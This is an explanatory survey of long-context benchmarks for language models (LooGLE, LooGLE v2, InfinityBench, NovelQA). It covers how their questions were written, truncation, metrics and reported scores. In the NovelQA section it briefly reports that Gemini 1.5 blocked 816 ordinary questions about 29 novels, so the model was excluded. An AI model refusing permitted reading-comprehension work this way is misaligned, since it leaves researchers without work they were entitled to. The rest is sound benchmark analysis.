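| Research papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post their work | 516 | 16,988 | 20,887 | Summaries (516) |
| Wikipedia articles | 105 | 17,604 | 21,017 | Short-dependency questions (1,951), long-dependency questions (459) |
| Film and television scripts | 155 | 28,483 | 36,412 | Masked names (2,880), long-dependency questions (642) |

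A new document can still be about old facts. Two of the Wikipedia articles cover a Spanish architect who qualified in 1951 and the urban planning of Barcelona, and a model could have learned about either from older sources. A 2026 model has also very probably trained on texts from 2022, so the documents' dates no longer ensure that they are new to it.

A short-dependency task needs only one part of the document. GPT-3.5 wrote the short-dependency questions from single segments of the Wikipedia articles, and people corrected them. For the masked-name task, GPT-3.5 summarised a segment of a script, and a program blanked out up to five names of people, places or organisations in the summary. The tested model had to restore the names from the full script.

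People wrote the 1,101 long-dependency questions, which need evidence from widely separated parts of a document. Li and colleagues recruited university students, forbade them to use language models, and put each document through three steps:

1. The questioner read the document, wrote five to ten questions, answered them and marked the evidence. No more than four questions could be of the same type. The recommended evidence span was at least 5,000 words.
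2. The answerer, who didn't know who the questioner was, read the document and answered the questions without seeing the questioner's answers. The answerer also reported questions that were unclear or had no definite answer.
3. The questioner revised the questions in response to these comments and combined the two sets of answers into a final one.

LooGLE's question writers knew the answers in advance, which is a drawback compared with Qasper, whose question writers had read only the abstract. But knowing the full text let LooGLE's writers deliberately choose evidence from distant parts of it.

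### One question of each long-dependency type

**Multiple retrieval** questions require several facts from different places in a document. One about the Spanish architect is "What were some of the architectural projects José Luis Picardo worked on?" The article first mentions his work for a state-run hotel chain. It mentions a foundation's headquarters about 7,800 words later, and an arena for riding displays 650 words after that. The reference answer lists all three. The word "some" is a weakness, since a model that named only two would have answered the question as worded.

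In **timeline reordering**, the model gets a list of events and has to put them in chronological order. The same article describes four of Picardo's building projects in this order: Guadalupe (begun in 1963), Pedraza (1965), Sigüenza (1964) and Puebla de Alcocer (1969). The evidence span is about 5,800 words. The correct answer swaps Pedraza and Sigüenza, so a model that copies the article's order gets it wrong. Four events can be ordered in 24 ways, so a random guess would be right about 4% of the time.

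**Computation.** One question asks how much Barcelona's population grew between the end of the 19th century and 1970. The article gives 400,000 inhabitants for the end of the century and, 7,600 words later, 1,745,142 for 1970. The reference answer is the difference:

1,745,142 − 400,000 = 1,345,142

The subtraction is easy, but the model has to find both numbers and ignore the 1950 population of 1,280,179, which the article gives in the same sentence as the 1970 figure.

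**Comprehension.** Another question about Barcelona is which event was the turning point in its territorial expansion in the 19th century. The reader has to notice that the city was still confined within its walls, follow its growth and decide which event mattered most. The reference answer is the demolition of the walls and the donation of the Citadel, a fortress, to the city. The question is easier than this suggests, because the article states in one sentence that demolishing the walls completely changed the city. It is also hard to mark, because it calls for one event and the reference answer gives two, so a strict judge could reject "the demolition of the walls" on its own.

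### What happened when GPT-4 received less text

Li and colleagues tested how much of a document GPT-4 needed. They used a version with a 32,000-token window and shortened the documents to four lengths by removing the middle. For example, an 8,000-token input kept the first and last 4,000 tokens. GPT-4 also graded the results. It scored each summary of a paper from 0 to 100 against the paper's real abstract, which the model had not seen when writing the summary, and marked each long-dependency answer as right or wrong.

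| Maximum input (tokens) | Paper summaries (rating out of 100) | Long-dependency answers marked right |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 82.75 | 38.34% |
| 16,000 | 82.82 | 47.55% |
| 24,000 | 83.15 | 50.61% |
| 32,000 | 82.84 | 54.65% |

Giving GPT-4 32,000 tokens of text instead of 8,000 raised its share of right answers by 16 percentage points, but raised the rating of its summaries by less than a tenth of a point. The 8,000-token limit cut off more than 60% of an average paper.

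Li and colleagues attribute this to how researchers write papers. The introduction usually sets out the problem, the method and the main results, and the conclusion repeats them. An abstract contains much the same information, so a model can produce a good imitation by rephrasing those two sections, without using the proofs, experiments or tables in between. The first 4,000 tokens, about 3,000 words, usually include the whole introduction. The last 4,000 may contain an appendix instead of the conclusion, but the introduction has most of the same information.

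The judge's scores might also have been too crude to show a difference. The judge was told to consider fluency and grammar as well as completeness and consistency, and a model can write fluently about a paper it has only partly read. A separate version of GPT-4 with an 8,000-token window scored 85.42, so changing the version made more difference than quadrupling the input. But ROUGE-L, which doesn't depend on a judge, was just as flat, at 24.7 with 8,000 tokens and 24.3 with 32,000, so the summaries did not get any closer to the abstracts.

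The summaries were of research papers, while the long-dependency questions were about Wikipedia articles and scripts, so the experiment alone can't show whether the summary task or the structure of papers made the missing text unimportant. Qasper helps here because its questions are about papers. On extractive questions, Dasigi and colleagues' model scored 6.6 with only the introduction and 31.0 with the full text. A model clearly needs the middle of a paper to answer questions about that part, although it needs little of it to write an abstract.

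A good score for summarising research papers is therefore weak evidence that a model can read a long text. The same problem could affect any document that summarises itself near the beginning or end, such as a government report with an executive summary. A test of long reading needs a summary that depends on the middle of the document, or a marker who checks for details from the middle. Novels suit such a test better because they rarely open with a summary of their plot.

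### Timeline questions: two conflicting accounts

Li and colleagues write that models did well on comprehension and multiple retrieval but fell short on timelines and computation, a claim that does not match their own table of results.

| Model (window in tokens) | Multiple retrieval | Timeline | Computation | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (32,000) | 43.6% | 64.4% | 37.4% | 61.3% |
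| GPT-3.5 (16,000) | 36.9% | 55.7% | 24.7% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4 (8,000) | 31.9% | 61.4% | 22.5% | 45.8% |

All three models did best on timelines. GPT-4 with the larger context window did worst on computation and second worst on multiple retrieval. The text matches the table only on computation and comprehension.

The table may overstate the models' accuracy on timelines. A separate automated analysis found that 52.8% of the larger-window GPT-4's timeline answers were not in a standard format, for example because they were empty or had too many or too few events. At most 47.2% could therefore have been strictly correct, yet the judge accepted 64.4%. Some of the extra answers may have given the right order in an unusual form, but the judge may also have accepted wrong answers. Either way, these scores don't support the claim that timelines were a particular weakness, and they come from a version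 of GPT-4 released in June 2023.

### LooGLE v2: longer documents and automatic questions

Some of the same researchers built a successor, *LooGLE v2* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for models with much larger context windows. It replaces the papers, articles and scripts with material from law, finance, computer games and software. The documents range from 16,000 to 2 million tokens and average about 250,000, more than ten times the length of LooGLE's research papers. The benchmark has 1,934 questions in ten tasks. The table gives the scores of GPT-4.1, the best of the ten models in the main test.

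| Domain | Documents | Tasks, with GPT-4.1's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 33 US court cases, with libraries of laws and earlier cases | Restore a missing reference to a law (69.4%) or to an earlier case (81.7%) |
| Finance | 180 annual reports of companies | Calculate a financial measure (90.0%), follow a trend (48.0%), compare companies (72.5%) |
| Games | 150 match records from the shooting game Counter-Strike 2 and 100 logs from Crafter, a survival game | Work out the surroundings (42.6%), players' behaviour (71.3%) or the rules (40.0%) |
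| Software | 40 collections of Python code, and versions of six larger projects before and after a change | Count the steps between two functions (33.2%), identify the changed files (65.9%) |

Programs produced the answers to these questions, so no annotator had to read 250,000 tokens to write them. In the task about functions, a program maps which function calls which. If function A calls B, and B calls C in another file, the program records two steps from A to C, and the model has to work out the same number from the code. In the task about changed files, the answer comes from the software that programmers use to record changes. He and colleagues score this task by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of files in both the model's list and the true list divided by the number in at least one of them. If two files changed and the model names one of them plus two wrong ones, the score is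 1/4.

They can use the same method to add new documents regularly, which helps prevent contamination. The court cases date from after 2024 and the Counter-Strike records from 2025. The annual reports are at greater risk because they go back to 2020 and companies' figures are widely available online.

GPT-4.1 scored highest overall with 59.2%, followed by OpenAI's o3-mini with 43.2% and DeepSeek-R1 with 41.9%. The size of its lead is hard to interpret because it had a window of a million tokens, against 200,000 for o3-mini and 64,000 for DeepSeek-R1, and He and colleagues cut the middle out of any document that did not fit. Even with the larger window, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell noticeably on inputs above 128,000 tokens, and o3-mini beat it on the task about functions, 42.3% to 33.2%. On that task, GPT-4.1 was not far ahead of several small models that scored about 24% and showed little ability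 elsewhere.

GPT-4.1 is well behind the leading models of late 2026, so 59.2% should not be taken as the current limit. The benchmark's website, MuLabPKU's *Are LLMs Ready for Real World Long Dependency Challenges?* (2025), has a public leaderboard with separate rankings for the four domains. Later studies have used parts of the benchmark. *OctoLong* (2026), which trains small open models on code from several projects at once, reports 26.4% on the software questions for its 8-billion-parameter model. A version trained without this code scored 3.5 points lower. He and colleagues reported 26.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model of the same size from 2024, which is almost the same as the full *OctoLong* model's score.

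Another approach avoids reading the whole document. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) describes a program for LooGLE v2 questions with at least 500,000 tokens of text. A language model chooses search terms and extracts facts from the passages found. The program then processes those facts according to the type of source, for example by calculating a financial measure, following the calls between functions or counting events in a game. Its training examples use invented documents, including fictional annual reports with random numbers and game logs in nearly the same format as the real ones. Such imitations are easy to produce because LooGLE v2's questions follow fixed rules.

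## InfinityBench: novels with changed names and scripts with hidden speakers

InfinityBench, also written ∞BENCH, contains whole novels, with the characters' names changed to make it harder for models to answer from memory. LooGLE's makers left out books because most of the suitable ones were not free to use. *∞BENCH* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes InfinityBench as the first language-model benchmark with an average length above 100,000 tokens. It has 12 tasks and 3,946 examples in English and Chinese.

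### The novel and script tasks

Five of the tasks use novels or scripts, and they account for 1,072 of the examples. The other seven involve arithmetic, computer programs, and random numbers and codes hidden in long texts.

| Task | Examples | Average input (tokens) | What the model has to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of English novels | 103 | 103,500 or 171,500 | A summary (references average 1,100 tokens) |
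| Questions about English novels | 351 | 192,600 | A few words |
| Multiple choice about English novels | 229 | 184,400 | One of four options |
| Questions about Chinese novels | 189 | 2,068,600 | A few words |
| Masked names in English scripts | 200 | 103,600 | A character's name |

The paper gives the lower figure for the summary task, and the project's web page, *InfiniteBench*, gives the higher one. The higher one is more plausible because *HELMET*, which reuses the task, lists a median length of 154,000 tokens.

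Zhang and colleagues put the average length of all the examples at about 200,000 tokens. Without the 189 questions about Chinese novels, the average would be about 121,000.

The English tasks share one set of novels. In *HeadMem*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) count 86 books used for the 580 open and multiple-choice questions, about seven per book. The researchers who built InfinityBench annotated the data themselves without pay, and at least two others checked each item. The researchers acknowledge that the work was tiring and that some errors probably remain.

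### Key entity replacement

The paper lists two study-guide websites, SparkNotes and CliffsNotes, as its sources for the novels. Such sites cover books that schools often teach, so models have probably been trained on both the books and a lot of writing about them.

To counter memorisation, Zhang and colleagues use key entity replacement. Annotators replace the prominent names in a novel, such as those of the main characters, with unrelated ones, and make the same changes in the questions, answers and reference summaries. If *The Harbour Clock* were famous, Ilse might become Martha throughout, and the question would be where Martha had hidden the key. A model that had only memorised a sentence about Ilse would then have to work out that Martha was the same person. The plot and the prose stay the same, however, so a model might still recognise the book.

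Some novels kept their original names because they were too new or too little known for models to identify. The project's web page describes the Chinese books as newly collected.

### Aggregation and filtering questions

Annotators wrote two main types of question, both meant to need more than one short passage.

An aggregation question combines information from all over the novel. Zhang and colleagues' example is "How much money in total did A spend on lunch?" Suppose Ilse spends 3 shillings on lunch in chapter 4, 5 shillings in chapter 17 and 4 shillings in chapter 26. She also spends 6 shillings on dinner in chapter 20. The answer is 3 + 5 + 4 = 12 shillings. A model that misses chapter 17 will answer 7, and one that includes the dinner will answer 18. The question doesn't give the number of lunches, so one or two passages aren't enough to show whether the model has found them all.

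A filtering question asks for one item among several similar ones, such as "What color dress did A wear when A met B for the second time?" Suppose Ilse wears a blue dress when she meets the harbour master in chapter 3, a green one when they meet in chapter 14 and a grey one when they meet in chapter 22. The answer is green. A search for "dress" might find all three passages, but the model also has to rule out other meetings where the narrator doesn't mention clothes.

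The multiple-choice questions come from the same procedure, and annotators were told to make the wrong options challenging. Later results suggest that a limited number of retrieved passages is often enough to answer these questions, although Zhang and colleagues say it is not sufficient for their tasks. In *Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the open model Qwen2.5-72B on them without giving it the whole book. It got 72.05% right with only a machine-written summary of the novel, 75.55% with three passages from an ordinary search program, and 86.90% with ten. A search program that also used the summary to interpret the question raised the ten-passage score to 90.39%. Having four options to choose from makes it easier to answer from incomplete evidence, so the open questions may still need more of the book.

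### Reference summaries and masked names

The reference summaries also came from the web. Annotators removed material that was not part of the summary, such as readers' comments, and changed the names to match the altered novel.

For the masked-name task, Zhang and colleagues took film and drama scripts from an online database. A program hides one randomly chosen occurrence of a character's name, and the model has to give the name the scriptwriter uses for that character. If a script has fewer than 100,000 tokens, the program pads it with other scripts. A typical film script has about 34,000 tokens, so an average input is about as long as three scripts. Much of the text can therefore concern characters who have nothing to do with the answer, much like the filler in a needle-in-a-haystack test.

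### First results, on several different scales

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude 2, Kimi-Chat from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and YaRN-Mistral, a small open model. Running GPT-4 cost about $5,000. They had no API access to Claude 2, so three of them spent several weeks entering the examples by hand on a web page. The table includes one synthetic task, finding a five-digit passkey hidden in irrelevant text.

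| Task | Metric | GPT-4 | Kimi-Chat | Claude 2 | YaRN-Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey | Accuracy | 100.00 | 98.14 | 97.80 | 92.71 |
| English novels, multiple choice | Accuracy | 67.25 | 72.49 | 62.88 | 27.95 |
| English novels, open questions | Word overlap (F1) | 22.22 | 16.52 | 11.97 | 9.55 |
| Chinese novels, open questions | Word overlap (F1) | 23.06 | 18.62 | 10.53 | 16.98 |
| English novels, summaries | ROUGE-L-Sum | 14.73 | 17.93 | 14.45 | 9.09 |
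| Scripts, masked names | Accuracy (exact match) | 8.50 | 11.50 | 46.50 | 7.50 |

GPT-4's scores range from 8.50 to 100, but they do not measure how much harder one task is than another. Even accuracy depends on how easy the answers are to guess. A blind guess has a one-in-four chance of being right on a multiple-choice question, so YaRN-Mistral's 27.95% is close to chance. Guessing the right passkey is almost impossible.

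Scoring on the open questions gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer, so GPT-4's score of 22.22 does not mean that it answered 22% of them correctly. Correct but wordy answers lose points, although models were instructed to be very concise.

ROUGE-L-Sum, a version of ROUGE-L for multi-sentence summaries, is even harder to interpret. In *HELMET*'s tests with inputs of about 128,000 tokens, GPT-4o scored 17.0 on these novel summaries and Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model, scored 16.4. *HELMET* therefore introduced a model judge, which splits the reference summary into separate claims and checks how many of them the generated summary supports. The judge also checks how many sentences in the generated summary the reference supports. The final score combines the two shares with the F1 formula, and incoherent text gets 0. On that scale, GPT-4o scored 32.9 and Llama 3.2 1B scored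 3.1.

GPT-4o's score from the judge also rose when it read more of the novel, from 13.6 with about 8,000 tokens to 32.9 with about 128,000, while its ROUGE score rose only from 15.9 to 17.0. In LooGLE, four times as much text barely changed either a judge's ratings or the ROUGE scores of research paper summaries. InfinityBench's summary task is therefore a better test of reading long texts than its official metric makes it look.

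The masked-name scores are the hardest to explain. GPT-4 got 17 of the 200 names right and Claude 2 got 93, although an average script input fits in either model's context window. A model might have lost points by giving a full name where the script has only a surname, but the published scores don't separate these cases from real mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues also average the scores from all 12 tasks, although the tasks use different metrics. GPT-4's average is well ahead, at 45.63 against 37.06 for Claude 2 and 34.73 for Kimi-Chat, largely because of the synthetic and code tasks. On the novels, none of the three models is clearly best. *HELMET* found another odd ranking on InfinityBench, with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scoring below the 8-billion-parameter version.

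### Scores on novels with the middle removed

Many of the novels were too long for the models. Zhang and colleagues cut out the middle of those inputs and joined the two ends, on the assumption that key information such as instructions and book titles is usually near the start or end. This keeps the question, but can remove the evidence. GPT-4's window of 128,000 tokens could hold these shares of an average novel:

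English: 128,000 / 192,600 = 66%

Chinese: 128,000 / 2,068,600 = 6%

Yet GPT-4 scored 22.22 on the English questions and 23.06 on the Chinese ones. The project's web page gives slightly different scores, 22.44 and 25.96, and lists 175 Chinese questions instead of 189, but the Chinese score is higher there too.

If the evidence for the Chinese questions were spread evenly through the novels and each answer needed only one passage, GPT-4 would have received the evidence for about 6% of the questions. Answering all of those perfectly would have earned it about 6 points, or fewer if some questions needed several passages. At least 17 of its 23 points must therefore have another explanation.

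Much of the evidence may be near the beginning or end of the books. Writing questions about the middle of a two-million-token novel takes a lot of reading, and tired annotators may have concentrated on the parts they reached first. To check this, someone would have to mark where the evidence for each question is.

Partial credit could also explain some of the points. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so scoring programs often compare single characters, and a wrong answer can easily share a few with the right one. YaRN-Mistral's results fit this explanation. It had the same context window as GPT-4 and was near chance on the English multiple-choice questions, but it scored 16.98 on the Chinese questions and 9.55 on the English ones. The Chinese questions may also be easier, since they are different questions about different books.

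Memory is a less likely explanation for the Chinese score if the books really were new. It could have helped more with the English novels, despite the changed names.

The English results do not show a clear benefit from a larger window either. Kimi-Chat and Claude 2 had windows of 200,000 tokens, enough for an average English novel, but GPT-4 beat both on the open questions while receiving only two-thirds of such a novel. It may have been better at using the text it received, or many answers may not have depended on the missing part. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy generally fell as inputs got longer, but they tested this only on program-generated tasks, not on the novels.

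### No clear "lost in the middle" pattern

Zhang and colleagues also compared accuracy by where the evidence appeared in the text. They did this for three tasks, including identifying masked names in scripts and looking up values in a long list of keys. They did not find the consistently lower accuracy for evidence in the middle that Liu's group had reported. GPT-4 did better with early answers in the key-value task and with late ones in the scripts. Position made little difference to Claude 2's accuracy. Kimi-Chat and YaRN-Mistral did best with answers near the end, except that YaRN-Mistral scored zero at every position in the key-value task.

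They suggest that the pattern may occur only with certain models and tasks. Liu's group had used other models and inputs of at most 16,000 tokens, about an eighth as long. But InfinityBench is weak evidence against the pattern in stories, because GPT-4 got only 17 masked names right, too few to show how its accuracy varied across a script. Truncation also affected the key-value task, where Kimi-Chat's accuracy fell steeply in the middle because the cut had removed the answers.

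### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use InfinityBench, mostly to test changes to small open models. *LongAct* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-8B before and after a new kind of training for long texts. *Stacked from One* (2026), a paper on extending context windows, includes the benchmark among its tests. The table lists some recent scores alongside GPT-4's from 2024.

| Model | Open questions, English (F1) | Multiple choice (accuracy) | Summaries (ROUGE) |
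|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (Zhang and colleagues) | 22.22 | 67.25 | 14.73 |
| Qwen2.5-72B with ten retrieved passages (Li and colleagues) | – | 90.39 | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B with ten retrieved passages (Li and colleagues) | – | 84.28 | – |
| Qwen3-8B before the new training (*LongAct*) | 25.09 | 54.15 | 14.18 |
| Qwen3-8B after it (*LongAct*) | – | 59.39 | 15.83 |

Even before the new training, Qwen3-8B, with only 8 billion parameters, scored higher than GPT-4 on the open questions. Some of its lead may come from shorter answers, which word-overlap F1 rewards. After the training, it was still behind GPT-4 on multiple choice. Summary scores have hardly changed in two years, but the ROUGE scores for GPT-4o and a tiny model were nearly the same, so these scores don't show whether the summaries have improved.

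Researchers also still truncate the novels. For full-context reading, Ma and colleagues cut the middle out of every book above 130,560 tokens. The median book has 155,656 tokens, so at least half of them lose some text, and the longest, at 744,421, loses more than four fifths. *Moment-KV* (Jana, Nishad and Singh, 2026) uses the 103 summaries to test a way of saving memory while a model writes, and it too keeps only the first and last parts of oversized novels. On this task, the method nearly matched a model with unrestricted memory. The comparison is fair because both conditions used the same shortened novels, but it does not measure how well either would summarise a whole book.

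There appear to be no published scores for the leading models of 2026 on InfinityBench's novel and script tasks. The closest available results are in *MEMENTO* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), which tested two strong models on four other sets of questions about books. With the book in the context window, GPT-5.5 answered 56.7% of questions correctly and the open model GLM-5.3 answered 74.3%, as judged by a language model. These percentages can't be compared with InfinityBench's F1 scores.

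A million-token window would now fit every input in the English tasks without truncation, since the longest has 835,000 tokens by *HELMET*'s count. The average Chinese novel in the benchmark is still about twice as long as that window.

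## NovelQA: questions from readers who already knew the novel

NovelQA has 2,305 questions about 89 English novels, and for each question an annotator supplied either the passages that support the answer or the reasoning behind it. InfinityBench does not record where in a novel each answer is, so its scores can't show how much of the book a model needed. Wang and colleagues released NovelQA in 2024 and published it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. An average input, made up of a novel and its questions, is more than 200,000 tokens long.

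### How students wrote the questions

Wang and colleagues recruited annotators who had already read some long novels, because paying people to read them would be expensive. The annotators, mostly university students of English literature, chose which books to write about. Each student wrote 20 to 30 questions per novel and earned $1.11 to $1.39 per question.

About half the questions came from templates that students completed with a name or an event. For example, students could ask how many times a character has done something, who a minor character is, or what three of a character's aliases are. The researchers first tested GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, then designed the templates around what those models got wrong, mainly information spread over several chapters and details that do not matter to the main theme. They also drew on about fifteen books about fiction and narrative. For the other half,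 students wrote any difficult question they could think of.

Three of the researchers checked every item and dropped about a fifth, including any that called for an opinion. Students also answered multiple-choice questions about novels they knew but had not written about. Agreement was very high, with a kappa of 0.946, so the questions are mostly clear to someone who has read the book.

NovelQA uses deliberately difficult questions, so a model would probably score higher on an ordinary reader's questions. But the novels that students read for their courses are also in models' training data, and GPT-4 could answer about a third of the open questions without being given the book.

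### Three levels of complexity and seven aspects

Wang and colleagues labelled each question in two ways. The first label describes how much text the answer depends on:

- **Single-hop** questions need one sentence or a few neighbouring ones. An example from *Murder on the Orient Express* is "According to the Colonel, what did he smoke in McQueen's compartment?"
- **Detail** questions also need only a sentence or two, but about something too minor to affect the rest of the plot. One asks how many candles Madame Magloire lit for the Bishop's last dinner with Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*.
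- **Multi-hop** questions combine several paragraphs or chapters, such as how many voyages Robinson Crusoe has been on.

The second label is the aspect of the novel that the question is about.

| Aspect | Multi-hop | Single-hop | Detail | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times (counting) | 463 | 0 | 0 | How many times has Kitty kissed Walter? (*The Painted Veil*) |
| Meaning | 34 | 126 | 206 | Which chapter has a sentence with the same meaning as this one? (*A Tale of Two Cities*) |
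| Span | 34 | 0 | 0 | In which years do the earliest and latest events happen? (*Tess of the d'Urbervilles*) |
| Setting | 24 | 177 | 63 | Where did Diana's cousins leave for the Debating Club concert? (*Anne of Green Gables*) |
| Relation | 119 | 14 | 32 | What is the relationship between Jean Valjean and Ultime Fauchelevent? (*Les Misérables*) |
| Character | 69 | 255 | 98 | Who is Miss Beirne? (*Dubliners*) |
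| Plot | 64 | 414 | 113 | What does Clarissa repair in preparation for the night's party? (*Mrs Dalloway*) |
| All | 807 (35.0%) | 986 (42.8%) | 512 (22.2%) | |

Counting questions make up 57% of the multi-hop group, so a model's multi-hop score depends heavily on how well it counts.

### Why counting takes the whole book

Like InfinityBench's question about the cost of lunches, the one about Kitty and Walter requires a model to find every instance, and there could be another on the last page. If a novel contains ten kisses and a model has a 90% chance of finding each one, its chance of finding all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

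Answer options help less with these questions than with others. For "How many times has Robert written letters to his sister?", the options are 9, 10, 11 and 12, so a model with only a rough idea of the number can't rule any of them out.

The question about the Colonel, by contrast, can be answered from the conversation about McQueen's compartment, without the rest of *Murder on the Orient Express*. Finding a short passage in a long novel is still a test, but a search program could find it, and a model with a small context window could then answer the question. The same is true of most of the single-hop questions, the largest group in the benchmark.

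Some detail questions require more reading than their label suggests. To find the chapter of *A Tale of Two Cities* that contains a paraphrased sentence, a model may have to compare the paraphrase with much of the book, and it also has to keep track of the chapters. The answer depends on a single sentence, but searching for the paraphrase's words may not find it.

Some counting questions don't test understanding well. One asks how many times the phrase "take away another man" appears in *Can You Forgive Her?* GPT-4 answered once, but the correct answer is twice, which any word processor's search function would find.

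### First results and the human score

The first round of tests covered GPT-4, two Claude models and two versions of the open model InternLM2. The version of the paper published in 2025 added four more.

| Model | Window (tokens) | Multiple choice | Open answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 97.00% | 90.00% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 200,000 | 77.92% | 62.30% |
| GPT-4o mini | 128,000 | 71.85% | 53.32% |
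| GPT-4 | 128,000 | 71.80% | 46.88% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 200,000 | 71.11% | 53.66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128,000 | 69.39% | 51.50% |
| Claude 2.1 | 200,000 | 66.84% | 46.04% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 | 62.31% | 42.65% |
| InternLM2 20B | 200,000 | 49.18% | 32.37% |
| InternLM2 7B | 200,000 | 43.51% | 30.90% |

Wang and colleagues also tried Gemini 1.5, but it blocked 816 questions about 29 of the novels, so they left it out. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported in *MEMENTO* that newer models had reached 71.9% (GLM-5.3) and 67.0% (GPT-5.5) on open answers with the whole novel in the context window.

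GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet were almost level on multiple choice, but Claude 3 Sonnet was nearly seven points ahead on open answers. GPT-4 scored 46.88% on open answers and 71.80% on multiple choice, and lucky guesses explain only part of the difference. If it had guessed blindly among the four options whenever it didn't know the answer, it would have scored about 60%. The options must also have helped it recognise answers it could not produce, or rule out wrong ones. GPT-4 had written the wrong options itself, but this gave it no apparent advantage in a pilot study, where both GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 scored about half a point lower on GPT-4's options than on Claude 2.1's.

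The human scores come from 100 questions about five novels, answered by people who had read the books but had not written questions about them. They gave open answers before taking the multiple-choice version, which may have raised their multiple-choice score of 97. With 100 questions, the standard error of the open-answer score is about three points. Several students at the same university had read each of the five novels, so these may not be typical of the 89 in the benchmark. The 28-point gap between people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on open answers is still far too large for the small sample to explain.

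### Scores by type, in 2024 and 2026

Two newer studies report scores by question type. In *Storyline Trees*, Ou and Lapata (2026) used the small open model Qwen3-30B. Their program divides a novel into scenes, outlines its storylines, and lets the model use the outline to select which scenes to retrieve next. In *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents*, Singh and Weems (2026) gave a Claude model retrieved passages from 60 of the public-domain novels. The table shows results from their simpler method, which retrieves the eight best-matching passages.

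| Type | GPT-4, open (2024) | Qwen3-30B with outline, open (2026) | GPT-4, multiple choice (2024) | Claude with eight passages, multiple choice (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 63.9% | 66.3% | 88.6% | – |
| Detail | 37.6% | 59.2% | 57.6% | – |
| Multi-hop | 32.8% | 30.5% | 60.2% | – |
| Plot | 65.9% | 67.3% | 90.4% | 79.1% |
| Character | 62.0% | 62.2% | 80.8% | 72.7% |
| Setting | 57.4% | 66.5% | 86.0% | 84.2% |
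| Relation | 41.7% | 38.4% | 72.7% | 73.0% |
| Meaning | 32.4% | 54.1% | 55.5% | 53.3% |
| Times (counting) | 21.2% | 22.4% | 45.8% | 29.6% |
| Span | 18.2% | 9.7% | 52.9% | 45.8% |

In the paper's table of multiple-choice scores, the labels for GPT-4 and InternLM2 20B are swapped, as a comparison with the overall scores shows. The figures here are corrected.

In 2024, GPT-4 got about one counting question in five right when it had to write the answer. Without those questions, its overall score on open answers would have been about 53% instead of 46.88%, and its multi-hop score would have been just under half instead of a third. Some of its answers may have been marked wrong because they gave a phrase such as "multiple times" instead of a number, and the judge was told to reject rough figures. InternLM2 20B, a much weaker model overall, scored 26.8% on counting. Many of the true counts may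 be low enough to guess, so a score in this range is poor evidence that a model did any counting.

The span score is based on only 34 questions, and six more right answers would have doubled GPT-4's result. The low score is still understandable, because a list of every city in a novel, or the years of its first and last events, is wrong if the model misses one item, as a count would be.

Qwen3-30B did much better than GPT-4 on detail and meaning questions but no better at counting. Ou and Lapata's program is at a disadvantage in counting because it retrieves only some of the scenes. But they also tested Tree of Agents, which splits the text into chunks, assigns each to a separate agent (a copy of the model with its own task) and has the agents share what they find. It got 23.7% of the counting questions right, so dividing up the reading did not solve the problem either.

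When Singh and Weems gave a Claude model only a few passages, it nearly matched GPT-4 on setting and relations but scored 16 points lower on counting, not far above guessing. Their other method, which first uses short summaries to pick promising chapters, did only slightly better, with 31.5%. The comparison with GPT-4 is loose because the models and the sets of novels differ.

Pal, Hovsepian and colleagues (2025), in *Tagging-Augmented Generation*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 1,035 multiple-choice questions, after removing those about text that did not fit in its context window. It correctly answered 90.1% of single-hop questions, 84.1% of detail questions and 56.7% of multi-hop questions. GPT-4 scored 60.2% on multi-hop questions, although these included some whose evidence it never received. Models therefore seem to have become far better at finding small facts between 2024 and 2025, without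 a similar improvement on questions that combine many passages. Labelling names, places, dates and other items in the novels to guide Claude raised its multi-hop score by only a quarter of a percentage point.

### Quoting the evidence

A right answer does not show that a model found the right passage, so Wang and colleagues had four models answer the questions again and quote the sentences that supported each answer. GPT-4 compared these quotations with the annotators' evidence and rated from 0 to 100 how well they matched that evidence, how relevant they were to the answer, and how sufficient they were to support it.

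| Model | Correctness | Relevance | Sufficiency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 29.5 | 38.1 | 27.7 | 31.7 |
| Claude 2.1 | 23.5 | 29.1 | 22.3 | 25.0 |
| InternLM2 20B | 6.4 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 8.8 |
| InternLM2 7B | 2.1 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 2.6 |

The ratings probably understate what the models found. After reading a whole novel and a long list of questions, they often left out the quotations they were told to give, and a missing quotation scored zero. InternLM2 in particular filled much of its output with meaningless placeholders. A model could also answer from memory and have no passage to quote.

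### Three kinds of error

Wang and colleagues sorted typical mistakes into hallucination, overlooking and miscounting.

In a hallucination, the model states something false about the story or about what the text contains. When asked how Miss Maria Ward and Lady Bertram are related in *Mansfield Park*, GPT-4 answered that they are sisters. They are the same person, before and after a marriage described in the novel's opening sentence, so the book's length doesn't explain the error.

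An example of overlooking involves Percy Grimm, the National Guard captain who kills Joe Christmas in *Light in August*. GPT-4 answered that Grimm does not appear in the novel. Wang and colleagues suggest that models miss minor figures because the rest of the book does not repeat such details, and because films and reviews leave them out. But Grimm enters only near the end of a long novel, so truncation may have removed his scenes from the text GPT-4 received.

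Miscounting is the error in the question about "take away another man".

### The fall after the 100,000th token

The recorded evidence also lets researchers compare accuracy in different parts of a book. Wang and colleagues divided the questions by whether the evidence came before or after the 100,000th token.

| Model | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Open, before | Open, after |
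|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83.17% | 59.22% | 53.64% | 32.01% |
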